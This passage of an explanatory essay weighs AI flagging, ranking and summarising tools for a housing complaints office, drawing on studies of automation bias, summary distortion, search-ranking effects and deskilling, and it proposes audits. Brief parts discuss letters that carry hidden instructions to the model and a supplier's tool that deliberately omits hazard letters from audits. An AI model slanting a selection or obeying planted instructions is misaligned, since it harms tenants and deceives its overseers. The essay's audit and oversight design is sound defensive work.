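This remedy has the most direct support, but that support is weaker than it first appears. In Kunar's second experiment, students missed 29% of cancers when the boxes appeared with the scan, and 21% when they had to answer first, then saw the boxes and answered again. False alarms did not increase. The first answer took one and a quarter seconds and the second about half a second, so the procedure added roughly 40% to the time for the initial look.

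However, students did not do significantly better on the cancers that had no box, which are the equivalent of unflagged hazards. The improvement came from scans where the box was in the wrong place. Kunar suggests that students saw a box, assumed the software had detected something they had missed, and changed their answer to "present". They did not have to say where the cancer was, so some of these answers may have been right for the wrong reason. Reading first also made students more willing to dismiss correct boxes, and they missed 11% of correctly marked cancers instead of 6%.

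People may also search less carefully when they know that help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people who expected marks looked at less of the image before seeing them than people who never expected any. The officer might similarly skim a letter if she knew the software would show her the important sentence a moment later. Asking her to record what the letter is about before the marks appear would make skimming harder.

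Making the marks optional is probably worse. When the students in Kunar's study could choose whether to see the boxes, they viewed them for only 34% of scans. They raised fewer false alarms than when the boxes appeared automatically (17% compared with 30%), but missed more cancers (32% compared with 26%). Drew and colleagues had found that making cues optional reduced the harm from incorrect cues, but they awarded points for good results, which may have encouraged people to use the cues more.

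#### Grading the flags

An all-or-nothing flag doesn't distinguish a letter that just missed the cut-off from one that is almost certainly harmless. Agarwal and colleagues tested a "stoplight" arrangement that reduced the AI's estimates to three levels. People were right 72.5% of the time, and their accuracy and effort were about the same as when they saw the exact estimates. The office could probably show "likely", "possible" or "unlikely" instead of a score such as 0.87. But nobody in the experiment saw an all-or-nothing signal, so the result doesn't show that three levels are better than two.

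Vague wording is not a substitute for grading. Patterson and Kunar thought the less certain label "Cancer Likely" might make people search more thoroughly than "Cancer Present", but they found fewer misses with "Cancer Present". The lowest grade also needs care, because "unlikely" on thousands of letters would be another explicit all-clear. A safer version would grade only the flagged letters and show nothing on the others.

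#### Stating the miss rate

Telling people about a tool's mistakes is easy, but the evidence on whether it helps is contradictory. Patterson and Kunar describe an experiment in which people relied less on detection software after the researchers presented it as more fallible. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* compared seven conditions, which differed in how accurate the software was and whether people knew its accuracy. People made worse decisions when they knew the accuracy.

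The wording may matter as much as the number. In the running example, "the tool misses one hazard in five" and "one unflagged letter in 225 reports a hazard" are both true, but the officer could reasonably take the first as a reason to keep looking and the second as a reason to stop. An office that wants her to read further should use the first and add an example of a hazard that the tool missed. Because a warning that nobody acts on mainly protects the supplier, the office should then measure whether she finds more hazards.

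#### Adding test letters

Seeded items are test items with known answers, placed in the normal workload to see whether readers catch them. Evans and colleagues showed that a busy hospital can use them for months without disrupting its work. The researchers used seeded items to measure misses, not to prevent them, and deliberately added so few that cancer would not seem common.

To make readers more alert, an office would have to add many test letters containing hazards. A batch of 1,000 unflagged letters contains four or five hazards. Adding 106 test letters with hazards would raise the share to 10%, the level at which people in Wolfe's experiment missed 16% of targets, compared with 30% when targets were rarer. It is unknown whether people reading letters would improve as much, and they might also start seeing hazards in harmless letters.

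The test letters should be old letters whose hazards the tool failed to flag, since invented ones are likely to be too obvious. The software should tell the officer that a letter was a test as soon as she has dealt with it, before anyone sends an engineer. Even a much smaller number of test letters would be useful, because the office could use them to estimate *u*, the one rate in the break-even formula that it can't get from the flags.

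#### Raising fewer false alarms

Fewer false alarms would leave the officer more time and might make her take each flag more seriously. But reducing them by raising the cut-off also leaves more real hazards unflagged. Suppose that halving the flags to 500 reduces the tool's recall from 80% to 70%. She saves 25 hours, but the number of unflagged hazards rises from 40 to 60. To break even, she must now find more than 45% of them instead of 20%. If she spends the 25 hours on unflagged letters, she will read 500 of them and come across about three hazards.

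A more accurate tool could reduce false alarms without missing more hazards. But the experiments with military cues suggest that she would also trust it more and be less likely to notice what it had missed.

#### Mixing flagged and unflagged letters

The office could get some of the benefit of test letters by changing the officer's reading order. Suppose she plans to read the 1,000 flagged letters and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged ones. If she reads them as separate piles, hazards make up 16% of the first pile and less than half a percent of the second. If the software shuffles them together and hides each letter's flag until she has read it, hazards make up about 8% of what she reads, and she cannot tell in advance which letters the tool left unflagged.

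Mixing flagged and unflagged letters doesn't give her more letters to read, but it delays the flagged hazards. The software should therefore shuffle each day's letters separately and send anything that looks like an emergency straight to her. The experiments on rare targets give good reason to expect she would read the unflagged letters more carefully. An office should still test this on its own mail by comparing how many known hazards she catches in mixed and separate piles.

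## Checking for slanted selection and distorted content

A preview that turns a yellow flame into "a fault" distorts the letter by misstating what the tenant wrote. A ranking that puts the same letter in 6,000th place affects selection, meaning which letters the officer reads. She never reads this one, even though the ranking misstates nothing in it. The premise that less model wording means less misaligned influence therefore holds at best for distortion, because cutting the wording does nothing to correct the ranking.

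Distortion also takes much less time to find than a missing flag. Anyone who has the letter can compare a summary with it in about three minutes. If 5% of summaries contained a serious distortion, checking 100 at random would take five hours and turn up about five. Finding missing flags requires reading letters that the tool did not flag. Since one unflagged letter in 225 reports a hazard, finding five such letters would mean reading about 1,125, which would take 56 hours.

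Tenants can also notice distortion more easily than slanted selection. A tenant who gets a refund and a routine repair date can phone to say that nobody read page three, but one who hears nothing can't tell whether the AI failed to flag their case or staff have an ordinary backlog.

### Distortion in summaries and answers

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. It counted a conclusion as overgeneralised if the summary dropped a limit on who or what the conclusion covered, changed it from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that two weekly doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, but a model's summary called the drug "an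 effective and safe treatment option".

The three worst models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how broadly they generalised. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. When several models summarised full medical articles, their odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times those of experts who summarised the same articles for a medical digest.

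By Peters and Chin-Yee's strict standard, a summary overgeneralises if it says that coffee "does not" raise the number of irregular heartbeats where the abstract said "did not". They did not check whether the broader claims were true. They suggest, but did not test, that models learn to overgeneralise because the people who rate their answers may prefer confident, widely applicable statements. If so, this would be a case of misalignment through training.

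All ten models are now old. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked laypeople, scientists and two newer models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate claims such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", which do not say how many patients benefit. Laypeople thought such claims applied more widely than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. The study tested interpretation rather than summarising, but it suggests that a lay reader won't supply a limit that a summary has dropped.

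The best-known figures on AI answers about the news come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters graded 2,709 answers they had collected in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

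Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants. Among answers graded by the BBC alone, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%. The assistants had to find their own sources, so these figures mix distortion with selection, and the journalists were judging products that compete with their employers for readers. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the broadcasters were still quoting the 45% figure in July 2026, when the assistants behind it were a year old.

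A more recent test found milder problems. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some gave outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied throughout it. The complaints office could easily encounter the same error, since housing law differs between England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland.

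Outright misstatement is becoming rare when a model is given the source. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers to questions about cancer research papers with no distortions, and their smaller versions made a few. But all four models left out things that experts had included, and the larger models left out slightly more.

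Omissions can change a decision even when every sentence in a summary is true. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini shorten 300 sections of large US companies' quarterly reports to about 4% of their length. Two other models read the originals and the summaries and judged whether the outlook was good, neutral or bad for investors. The summary changed the verdict on 31.5% of the reports. Rereading the original changed it on 7.0%, so most of the changes came from the summaries.

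The summaries mostly kept the headline results and dropped what qualified them. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the originals but only 9% in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues restored the missing context to summaries that had changed the verdict, 37% of the verdicts returned to the original. Adding the same number of other omitted facts restored only 16% to 19%. Some models' summaries made companies look better, while others made them look worse.

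The readers in this experiment were models, and a 100-word summary of a three-page letter keeps far more than 4%. But the pattern fits the example of "a problem with his boiler", so many of the problems in summaries now come from selection within a document. The officer can find these by opening one letter, which is far easier than finding selection between letters.

### Influence from the order of a list

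In Epstein and Robertson's *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), people read short introductions to election candidates, then said how they would vote before and after using a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same pages, but some people saw pages favouring one candidate listed first, and others saw pages favouring a rival listed first. Epstein and Robertson concluded that a biased ranking can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more".

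In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig points out that this number measures growth in a candidate's support, not the share of voters who moved. The most realistic experiment took place in India just before a real election. Of its 2,150 participants, 728 preferred the candidate their ranking promoted before they saw it, and 805 did afterwards. Support had grown by 10.6%, but only 3.6% of all participants had moved. Epstein and Robertson reached 20% by leaving out people who had turned against the promoted candidate. Zweig estimates that between 2% and 4% of voters shifted, depending on the candidate.

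The Indian experiment also had no group with a neutral ranking, so part of that small shift may have had other causes. The effects were much larger in the American experiments, where people chose between two Australian politicians they barely knew. The officer is more like those participants than the Indian voters, because she usually knows nothing about a letter until the tool shows it to her.

Most later experiments have found the effect again, though many come from the same research group. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, measured a shift of 39.0% on the same scale. Warnings about the bias reduced the shift, but only alternating the results between the candidates removed it. Noticing the bias may not prevent the shift either. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* reports that in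 one of the 2015 experiments, the 8.6% of people who noticed the bias moved further in its direction than everyone else.

The effect does not always appear. In a preregistered experiment on five debated topics, people with mild opinions saw results that were balanced overall but appeared in an order that favoured one side to differing degrees. Their opinions changed by similar amounts whatever the order.

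What people read may explain some of the variation. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) tested a measure of how slanted a ranking is, and found that it predicted changes of opinion only among people who clicked through to an article. If so, opening the sources doesn't protect readers from slanted selection, because the sources themselves persuade them. An officer who carefully reads 50 letters about one contractor's bad repairs will think badly of that contractor, even if there are many letters about the other contractors further down.

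An experiment in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* comes closest to directly testing the premise about wording. A biased ranking alone increased support for the favoured candidate by 44.1%. Adding an answer box above the ranking raised this only to 48.7%, a difference that could easily be chance, though with about 210 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The box did clearly reduce reading, as people who saw it clicked on 21% fewer results.

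*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a test outside the laboratory, on the feeds of 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension sent their feeds to a language model, which identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts. For a week, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants. In a parallel experiment, it added more such posts, taken from other participants' feeds.

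An earlier draft, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), reports that people shown fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale than people with unaltered feeds, and people shown more ended up 2.5 points cooler. Both confidence intervals came close to zero. The researchers equate the changes with about three years of the recent trend in American politics but don't show how long the changes lasted. Around three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X.

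Only the group whose hostile posts were moved down had feeds that were purely reordered, since the other group saw posts that would not otherwise have been there. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University. Yet participants whose hostile posts were moved down saw 91% fewer of them than people with unaltered feeds, because few scrolled far enough to reach them. In an overloaded office, letters ranked low are likewise less likely to be read.

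Another weakness of selection is that a ranking passes on whatever its sources contain. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. A substitute output can therefore sometimes correct a source, which a ranking can only move up or down. In the complaints office, if a tenant says nobody came, a summary could mention that a repair visit is on file.

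### How much a selection can carry

A flag is only one bit per letter, a yes or a no, which makes it sound nearly incapable of influence. An invented example shows why that is no tight limit. Suppose the tool must choose 2,000 of the 10,000 letters for the officer to read. The number of different selections it could make is

10,000! / (2,000! × 8,000!),

and the base-2 logarithm of that number is the amount of information, in bits, that a selection could encode. To a close approximation it is 10,000 × *H*(0.2), where

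*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

*H*(0.2) is about 0.72, so the selection could encode about 7,200 bits. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so that is equivalent to about 1,200 words. If the tool puts all 10,000 letters in order, the order could encode about 118,000 bits.

Hundred-word summaries of every letter would come to about six million bits on the same rough conversion, so triage greatly reduces the capacity for influence. But a harmful slant needs very little capacity. If the landlord uses 50 repair contractors, specifying which one to protect from complaints takes fewer than six bits. The calculation gives only an upper limit on capacity, and a tool is not likely to spell out messages in its flags.

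The better defence of triage is that a ranker is easier to hold to a rule. The rule "oldest letters first" allows only one correct order. The rule "flag any fault that could injure somebody" is looser. A tool with perfect recall must select all 200 hazard letters, but it can fill the other 1,800 places with any of the 9,800 harmless ones, and that choice could encode about 6,700 bits. Most of this freedom can only waste the officer's time. The dangerous choice is to leave out a hazard letter, which the rule forbids and a random audit can catch.

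Free text is harder to check against a rule because a letter has many acceptable summaries. Two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether "a problem with his boiler" is an error. In the broadcasters' study, 45% of answers were faulty when only significant problems counted, and 81% were faulty when minor ones counted too. An auditor of flags asks the same question about every letter and can therefore calculate an error rate.

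The office can also save the model version, the instruction and the scores, and rerun last month's letters whenever the supplier changes something. This lets people inspect the rule and its results, but not the model's internal workings.

Random audits are good at catching broad slants but often miss a few targeted omissions. If a tool hid five letters among 8,000 that nobody reads, a random sample of 1,000 would include none of the five about half the time. An office worried about deliberate manipulation by its supplier also needs other safeguards, such as running the model itself.

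### When authors write for the ranker

Once people know that a tool decides which letters get read, some will tailor their letters to it. They may copy phrases that trigger the flag, exaggerate, or repeat the alarming part in every paragraph. If the tool uses a language model, they may also include instructions to the model that a human reader would ignore or never notice.

When some senders write to trigger the flag, people who write normally are less likely to have their letters read. Suppose a claims company sends 500 letters that all mention a "risk to life" but report no hazard, and the tool flags every one. The officer then has 1,500 flagged letters instead of 1,000, and in the same 50 hours she can read only two-thirds of them. If she read them in random order, she would miss about 53 of the 160 flagged hazards.

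The same tricks can work on summaries, but the reader is more likely to notice them. If she reads in a summary that "the tenant repeatedly states that there is a risk to life", she can see that something is odd, whereas she can't tell from a high rank what caused it.

Keeping the criterion secret would make it harder to exploit, but also harder to inspect. This conflict is less severe for some criteria than for others. Writers can easily copy trigger words from a published list, but to exploit a published question such as "Does this letter describe a fault that could injure somebody?", they have to invent a fault, which an engineer's visit will expose. The office can also group near-identical letters and read one from each group before the rest.

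### An audit for slant

The complaints office can check its tool for slant in four ways:

1. Run pairs of letters that differ in one attribute.
2. Compare how often the tool flags letters from different groups.
3. Read a random sample of unflagged letters from each group.
4. Ask a second model what the tool left out.

Pairs are the cheapest because nobody has to read them each time. The office takes 200 old letters that report hazards and makes two versions of each. One says that the landlord's own repair team did the earlier work, and the other names an outside contractor. Nothing else differs, so the tool should treat the versions alike. Suppose it flags 160 of the outside versions and 140 of the in-house ones:

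| | In-house version flagged | In-house version not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside version flagged** | 134 | 26 |
| **Outside version not flagged** | 6 | 34 |

The useful cases are the 32 pairs in which the tool flagged only one version. If the contractor's name made no difference, these should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 26 to 6 would happen by chance in about one in 1,900 audits. Comparing 160 with 140 as if they came from separate sets of letters would give much weaker evidence, because a difference that large would happen by chance in about one in 50.

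The same method works for tenants' names, fluent and imperfect English, angry and mild wording, and threats of legal action. The office should also test identical copies of some letters, because a language model may give different answers to the same letter. It should send the test letters through the live system, in case the supplier's demonstration version behaves differently.

Pairs reveal only the slants that somebody thought to test, and changing one attribute can change another. For example, rewriting a letter in imperfect English may make the hazard less clear. Before the test, a person should read both versions and confirm that the hazard is equally clear in each.

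Comparing flag rates in real mail can reveal slants that nobody anticipated, but the results are harder to interpret. Suppose the tool flags 5% of letters about the in-house team and 15% of letters about an outside contractor. The tool may be slanted in the landlord's favor, or letters about the contractor may more often need flagging because the contractor repairs boilers while the in-house team paints fences.

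To find out, the officer has to read unflagged letters about both the in-house team and the contractor. If 500 letters about the in-house team contain ten hazards and 500 about the contractor contain two, the tool is probably overlooking the landlord's own failures. Reading these 1,000 letters takes 50 hours, as long as reading the sample for estimating recall. The recall sample can't be used instead, because a random thousand from the whole unflagged pile might include only a hundred or so letters about the in-house team.

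#### Asking a second model what is missing

Language models can also help people find faults in other models' work. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some in summaries that other people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers also found signs that models could detect flaws that their critiques didn't mention.

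Two years later, another OpenAI team trained CriticGPT, a critic for computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

Recent evidence on summaries is more modest. Lee and colleagues had an agent compare summaries by two models, check their disagreements against the original report, and choose the better one. This reduced the share of reports on which verdicts changed from 31.5% to 19.5%, but just instructing one model to keep caveats and comparisons reduced it to 21.2%. When the two candidate summaries were held fixed, choosing between them by checking the source beat choosing at random by only two percentage points.

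A second model may also miss the same things. In the test on cancer research papers, the four models tended to omit the same information. Those models came from only two companies, so a critic from a different supplier might do better. The critic should be given the full letter and required to quote any sentence the tool appears to have overlooked. The officer can then check the quotation against the letter in seconds and catch it if it's invented.

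For triage, the second model would read the unflagged letters. Suppose it finds half of the 40 missed hazards and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless letters. The officer would then spend ten hours reading about 200 extra letters and find 20 hazards. Finding 20 by reading unflagged letters at random would take about 225 hours. On these assumptions, the second model is well worth running, but both models would still miss 20 hazards, and a person could detect that only by reading a random sample of the letters neither model flagged.

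## Keeping readers' skills in practice

A random sample of unflagged letters is a useful check only if the person reading it can still spot a hazard without help. That takes three skills. She has to find what matters, both in the pile and within a letter. She has to understand it, by connecting a yellow flame on page three with a child's headaches. And she has to judge it, by deciding that this family needs a phone call today.

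A triage tool that ranks letters takes away the officer's practice at finding the important ones, and a tool that marks sentences takes away practice at finding the important parts of a letter. Both leave understanding and judgement to the officer. A full summary can take away practice at all three skills, because the software picks out the facts, puts them together and determines how serious they sound.

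All three are mental skills, so they may fade quickly without practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites research showing that unused skills fade faster for mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than for physical ones. For example, airline pilots who rely on automation retain their manual control of the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires.

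Deskilling is also separate from missing things while the tool is running. To measure it, researchers have to take the tool away.

### Two studies of a flagging tool

The closest evidence on flags comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box around possible polyps on the video while the doctor watches.

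The two studies below are about colonoscopy, in which a doctor has to recognise shapes on a moving image. The officer has to understand sentences and can turn back a page, so the studies apply only to the officer's skill at finding things, and only by analogy.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI software, in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed doctors at three clinics in Norway before they had the software, while they had it and after it was removed.

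| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without the software | 5,013, of which 3,274 without it |
| Timing of the later unaided work | While doctors used the software on other patients | After the software had gone |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection rate, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
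| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Less experienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that the odds of a detection fell. The fall of six percentage points in the Polish study is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study had no comparison group that never used the software. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully.

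In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique says that the doctors who started with the highest detection rates had the largest drops. Chance alone can produce this pattern, because a doctor with an unusually high rate in one three-month period was probably somewhat lucky and will tend to have a lower rate in the next.

The Norwegian result is evidence against a large loss but doesn't exclude a modest one. For the experienced doctors, the interval runs from about 23%, a fall, to about 31%, a rise. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies just outside that interval, but a loss of three or four points would fall within it. Pedersen and colleagues planned the study to detect a rise of five points.

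The Norwegian measure could also miss a loss of skill, because it excludes growths under 5 mm. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, the gain from detection software was concentrated in adenomas smaller than 10 mm, including those of 5 mm or less. If doctors come to depend on the software for small growths, those are probably the ones they will miss without it.

Timing matters too, because the Norwegian doctors' average covered months of later unaided work and would have risen if a lost skill came back after a few weeks. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish loss may have been temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software (26.7%) than before it, possibly because they paid it little attention. If so, they had not come to rely on it and would have lost little skill by the time it was removed.

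The apparent improvement among the less experienced doctors comes mostly from a change in how the work was divided. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last period, so they counted for less in the total. If each doctor had kept the same share of the work as before, the final rate would have been about 30%, slightly lower than the starting rate. These doctors had also gained more than a year of experience, so a flat result could hide a loss of skill.

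A temporary decline is therefore plausible while doctors regularly use a flagging tool, but a large, lasting decline is less plausible. The officer's situation is closer to the Polish one because she would use the tool every day and only occasionally read unsorted mail.

### Readers who lose their assistant

Most experiments on reading have lasted minutes rather than months. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, with 1,222 people in the United States. Each compared people who never had an AI assistant with people who had one for most of the task and then lost it.

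In the reading experiment, participants answered five practice questions for the SAT, a college entrance exam, and then three more without help. Among the 168 people analyzed, those who had used the assistant got 76% of the last three right, compared with 89% of those who had not. They also skipped 8% of these questions, while the others skipped 1%. An answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage in that time.

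Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task ought to take, so unaided work feels harder. This is likelier than a loss of reading ability, which doesn't decay in a 13-minute session. They tested people straight away, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the effect might be gone by the next morning or might be weaker in a real job. The complaints office should still worry about this kind of effect, because a reader who gives up during two pages about rent won't reach the part about the boiler.

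The two other experiments used fractions. In the larger, people who had lost the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it. The way people had used it seemed to matter:

| How people said they used the assistant | Share of them | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% |
| To get hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |

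A hint, like a flag, leaves the work to the person, so this finding seems to support routing over replacement. The support is weak because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task, even though the groups had done about equally well on a short test beforehand.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review in which several studies found that people performed better while using generative AI, but no better and sometimes worse once they lost access to it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that assistants that hold back answers can prevent such losses, but that earlier studies had not shown that these assistants leave people better off than working without AI.

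### Links and outlines compared with summaries

Few experiments directly compare AI outputs that direct people to sources with outputs that replace reading them. The largest set is reported in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025), which covers seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Some people learned about a topic from an AI synthesis and others from ordinary web links. Melumad and Yun conclude that people risk developing shallower knowledge from a synthesis, even when the core facts are the same, because they do not have to find and combine the sources themselves.

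Participants wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 evaluators who did not know its origin rated the advice written after AI use as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than advice written after web search, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out one weakness in the study, which is that participants' pay did not depend on how good their advice was. Someone with a real stake in the result might dig deeper after reading a synthesis.

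These experiments measured people's knowledge of a topic, not their skill. Still, an officer learns her job partly from the letters. After reading a few hundred, she knows how tenants describe a gas fault without recognizing it. She would learn much less from summaries that turn every such description into "a problem with his boiler".

In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with 20 people and found that they did not learn broadly better with a language model than with a search engine. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

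Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025), in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, compared AI summaries with a format closer to triage. In their study, 195 people aged 18 to 22 each worked through five passages from a college entrance exam. They read one passage without AI and saw only an AI summary of another. For a third, they saw the full text, which the software had divided under headings they could open and close. The other two came with chatbots. After each passage, they answered ten questions without being able to look back.

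Etkin and colleagues' finding that all four tools helped weaker readers and harmed stronger ones is less solid than it sounds. They used each person's score on the single passage without AI both to classify them as weak or strong and as the baseline. Readers who happened to do badly on that passage were counted as weak and seemed to improve with every tool, while those who happened to do well seemed to get worse. The same problem affects the result for the Polish doctors who started out performing best.

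Averaging over all 195 people avoids the problem. Combining the published group scores gives 69% for the ordinary passage, 68% for the outline and 62% for the summary. When Etkin and colleagues grouped people by earlier exam results instead, the summary scored five to six points below the outline in every group, but it was significantly worse than the ordinary passage, in the statistical sense, only for the strongest readers. On average, then, adding headings while keeping the whole text did little or no harm, while replacing the text with a summary did some. Part of the gap must come from questions about details the summary left out, and that part doesn't show that anybody became a worse reader.

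### Summaries beside the text

Summaries seem to do less harm when the reader still has the document in front of them. In *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) asked people to read documents of about 500 words with AI notes in the margin, and tested them two hours later. They expected notes that demanded more of the reader to improve comprehension, but found no measurable effect.

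In one experiment, 32 people tried six kinds of note, ranging from an AI summary of a passage to a note they wrote themselves. The median score was four out of six with the AI summaries and five with every other kind, a difference just short of statistical significance. Follow-up experiments with a 24-hour gap, and with harder documents and more questions, found no significant differences either. The samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect. More importantly, every participant had the whole document on the screen, so the summaries supplemented reading rather than replacing it.

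Another of their experiments is more relevant to flags. Thirty people either chose three passages for the software to summarise or let the software choose. Comprehension did not measurably differ between the two methods. Choosing took people 39 seconds longer, yet 23 of the 30 ranked it first, and a few said it made them actually read the document. The software also tended to pick passages near the beginning, while people spread their choices more evenly, so a tool that selects this way would be a poor guide to a letter with its hazard on page three.

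A larger study, *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, did find that effort mattered. Pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven English schools studied history passages with a chatbot, by taking notes, or both. Three days later, the 344 pupils in the analysis had understood and remembered more of the passages they had taken notes on, with or without the chatbot, than of those they had studied with the chatbot alone. Most preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. No group only read the passages, so the study can't show whether using the chatbot alone was better or worse than just reading.

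For the complaints office, this is another reason to have the officer write down what a letter needs before she sees the tool's assessment. The experiments support keeping the source in view. But no study here followed readers for months, so they don't show how much skill a reader would lose over a year of working from flags or summaries. Nor did any test whether people who had worked that way could still find a rare item in a pile.

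### A practice scheme

Nobody can yet predict how much skill readers will lose, so an office should measure the loss and provide some practice in the meantime. A reasonable scheme has three parts, each supported only by indirect evidence: a baseline measurement before the tool arrives, full reading for trainees, and regular sessions without the tool.

#### A baseline before the tool arrives

The office could take 400 old letters, 40 of which report a known hazard, and split them at random into two sets with 20 hazards each. The officer reads one set before the tool arrives and the other a year later, both times without help. Each set takes her ten hours. The office records how many hazards she finds, how long she takes and whether she tends to miss those on later pages.

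The case for a baseline is mostly logical. Without the earlier figure of 28.4%, nobody in Poland would have had reason to think 22.4% was low. The office can also randomly choose which letters she reads before and after, so a change in her score is unlikely to come from a change in the mail. In both colonoscopy studies, differences between patients could have affected the results.

One officer's results will still be rough. A drop from 16 hazards to 13 could easily be chance, so an office with several readers should pool their scores. Hazards are also five times as common in these sets as in real mail, which makes them easier to catch, so the scores overstate the share she would catch on an ordinary day. They are still useful for tracking her performance over time.

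Gan and Gan recount that in 2013 the US aviation regulator, worried about handling errors, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator had limited means of telling how often pilots did so. In medicine, Sánchez proposes auditing doctors' unassisted competence as a safety measure, but acknowledges that the idea still needs testing.

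#### Full reading for trainees

A new officer should first read whole letters without ranks, marks or previews, until she finds about as many known hazards as her experienced colleagues did at baseline. She would learn slowly from ordinary mail, because so few letters report a hazard. The office should add old hazard letters to her mail and tell her after each one what she missed.

The best evidence that relying on AI can weaken skills comes from an experiment cited by Liu and colleagues. High school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version that gave more guided help partly avoided this harm.

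The Norwegian study seems to suggest the opposite. Less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software (39.5%, up from 31.9%) and showed no clear loss afterwards, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to trainees first. But each of these doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. Their results are compatible with learning the job unaided and adding the tool later, but don't show what happens to people who have the tool from their first day.

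#### Regular sessions without the tool

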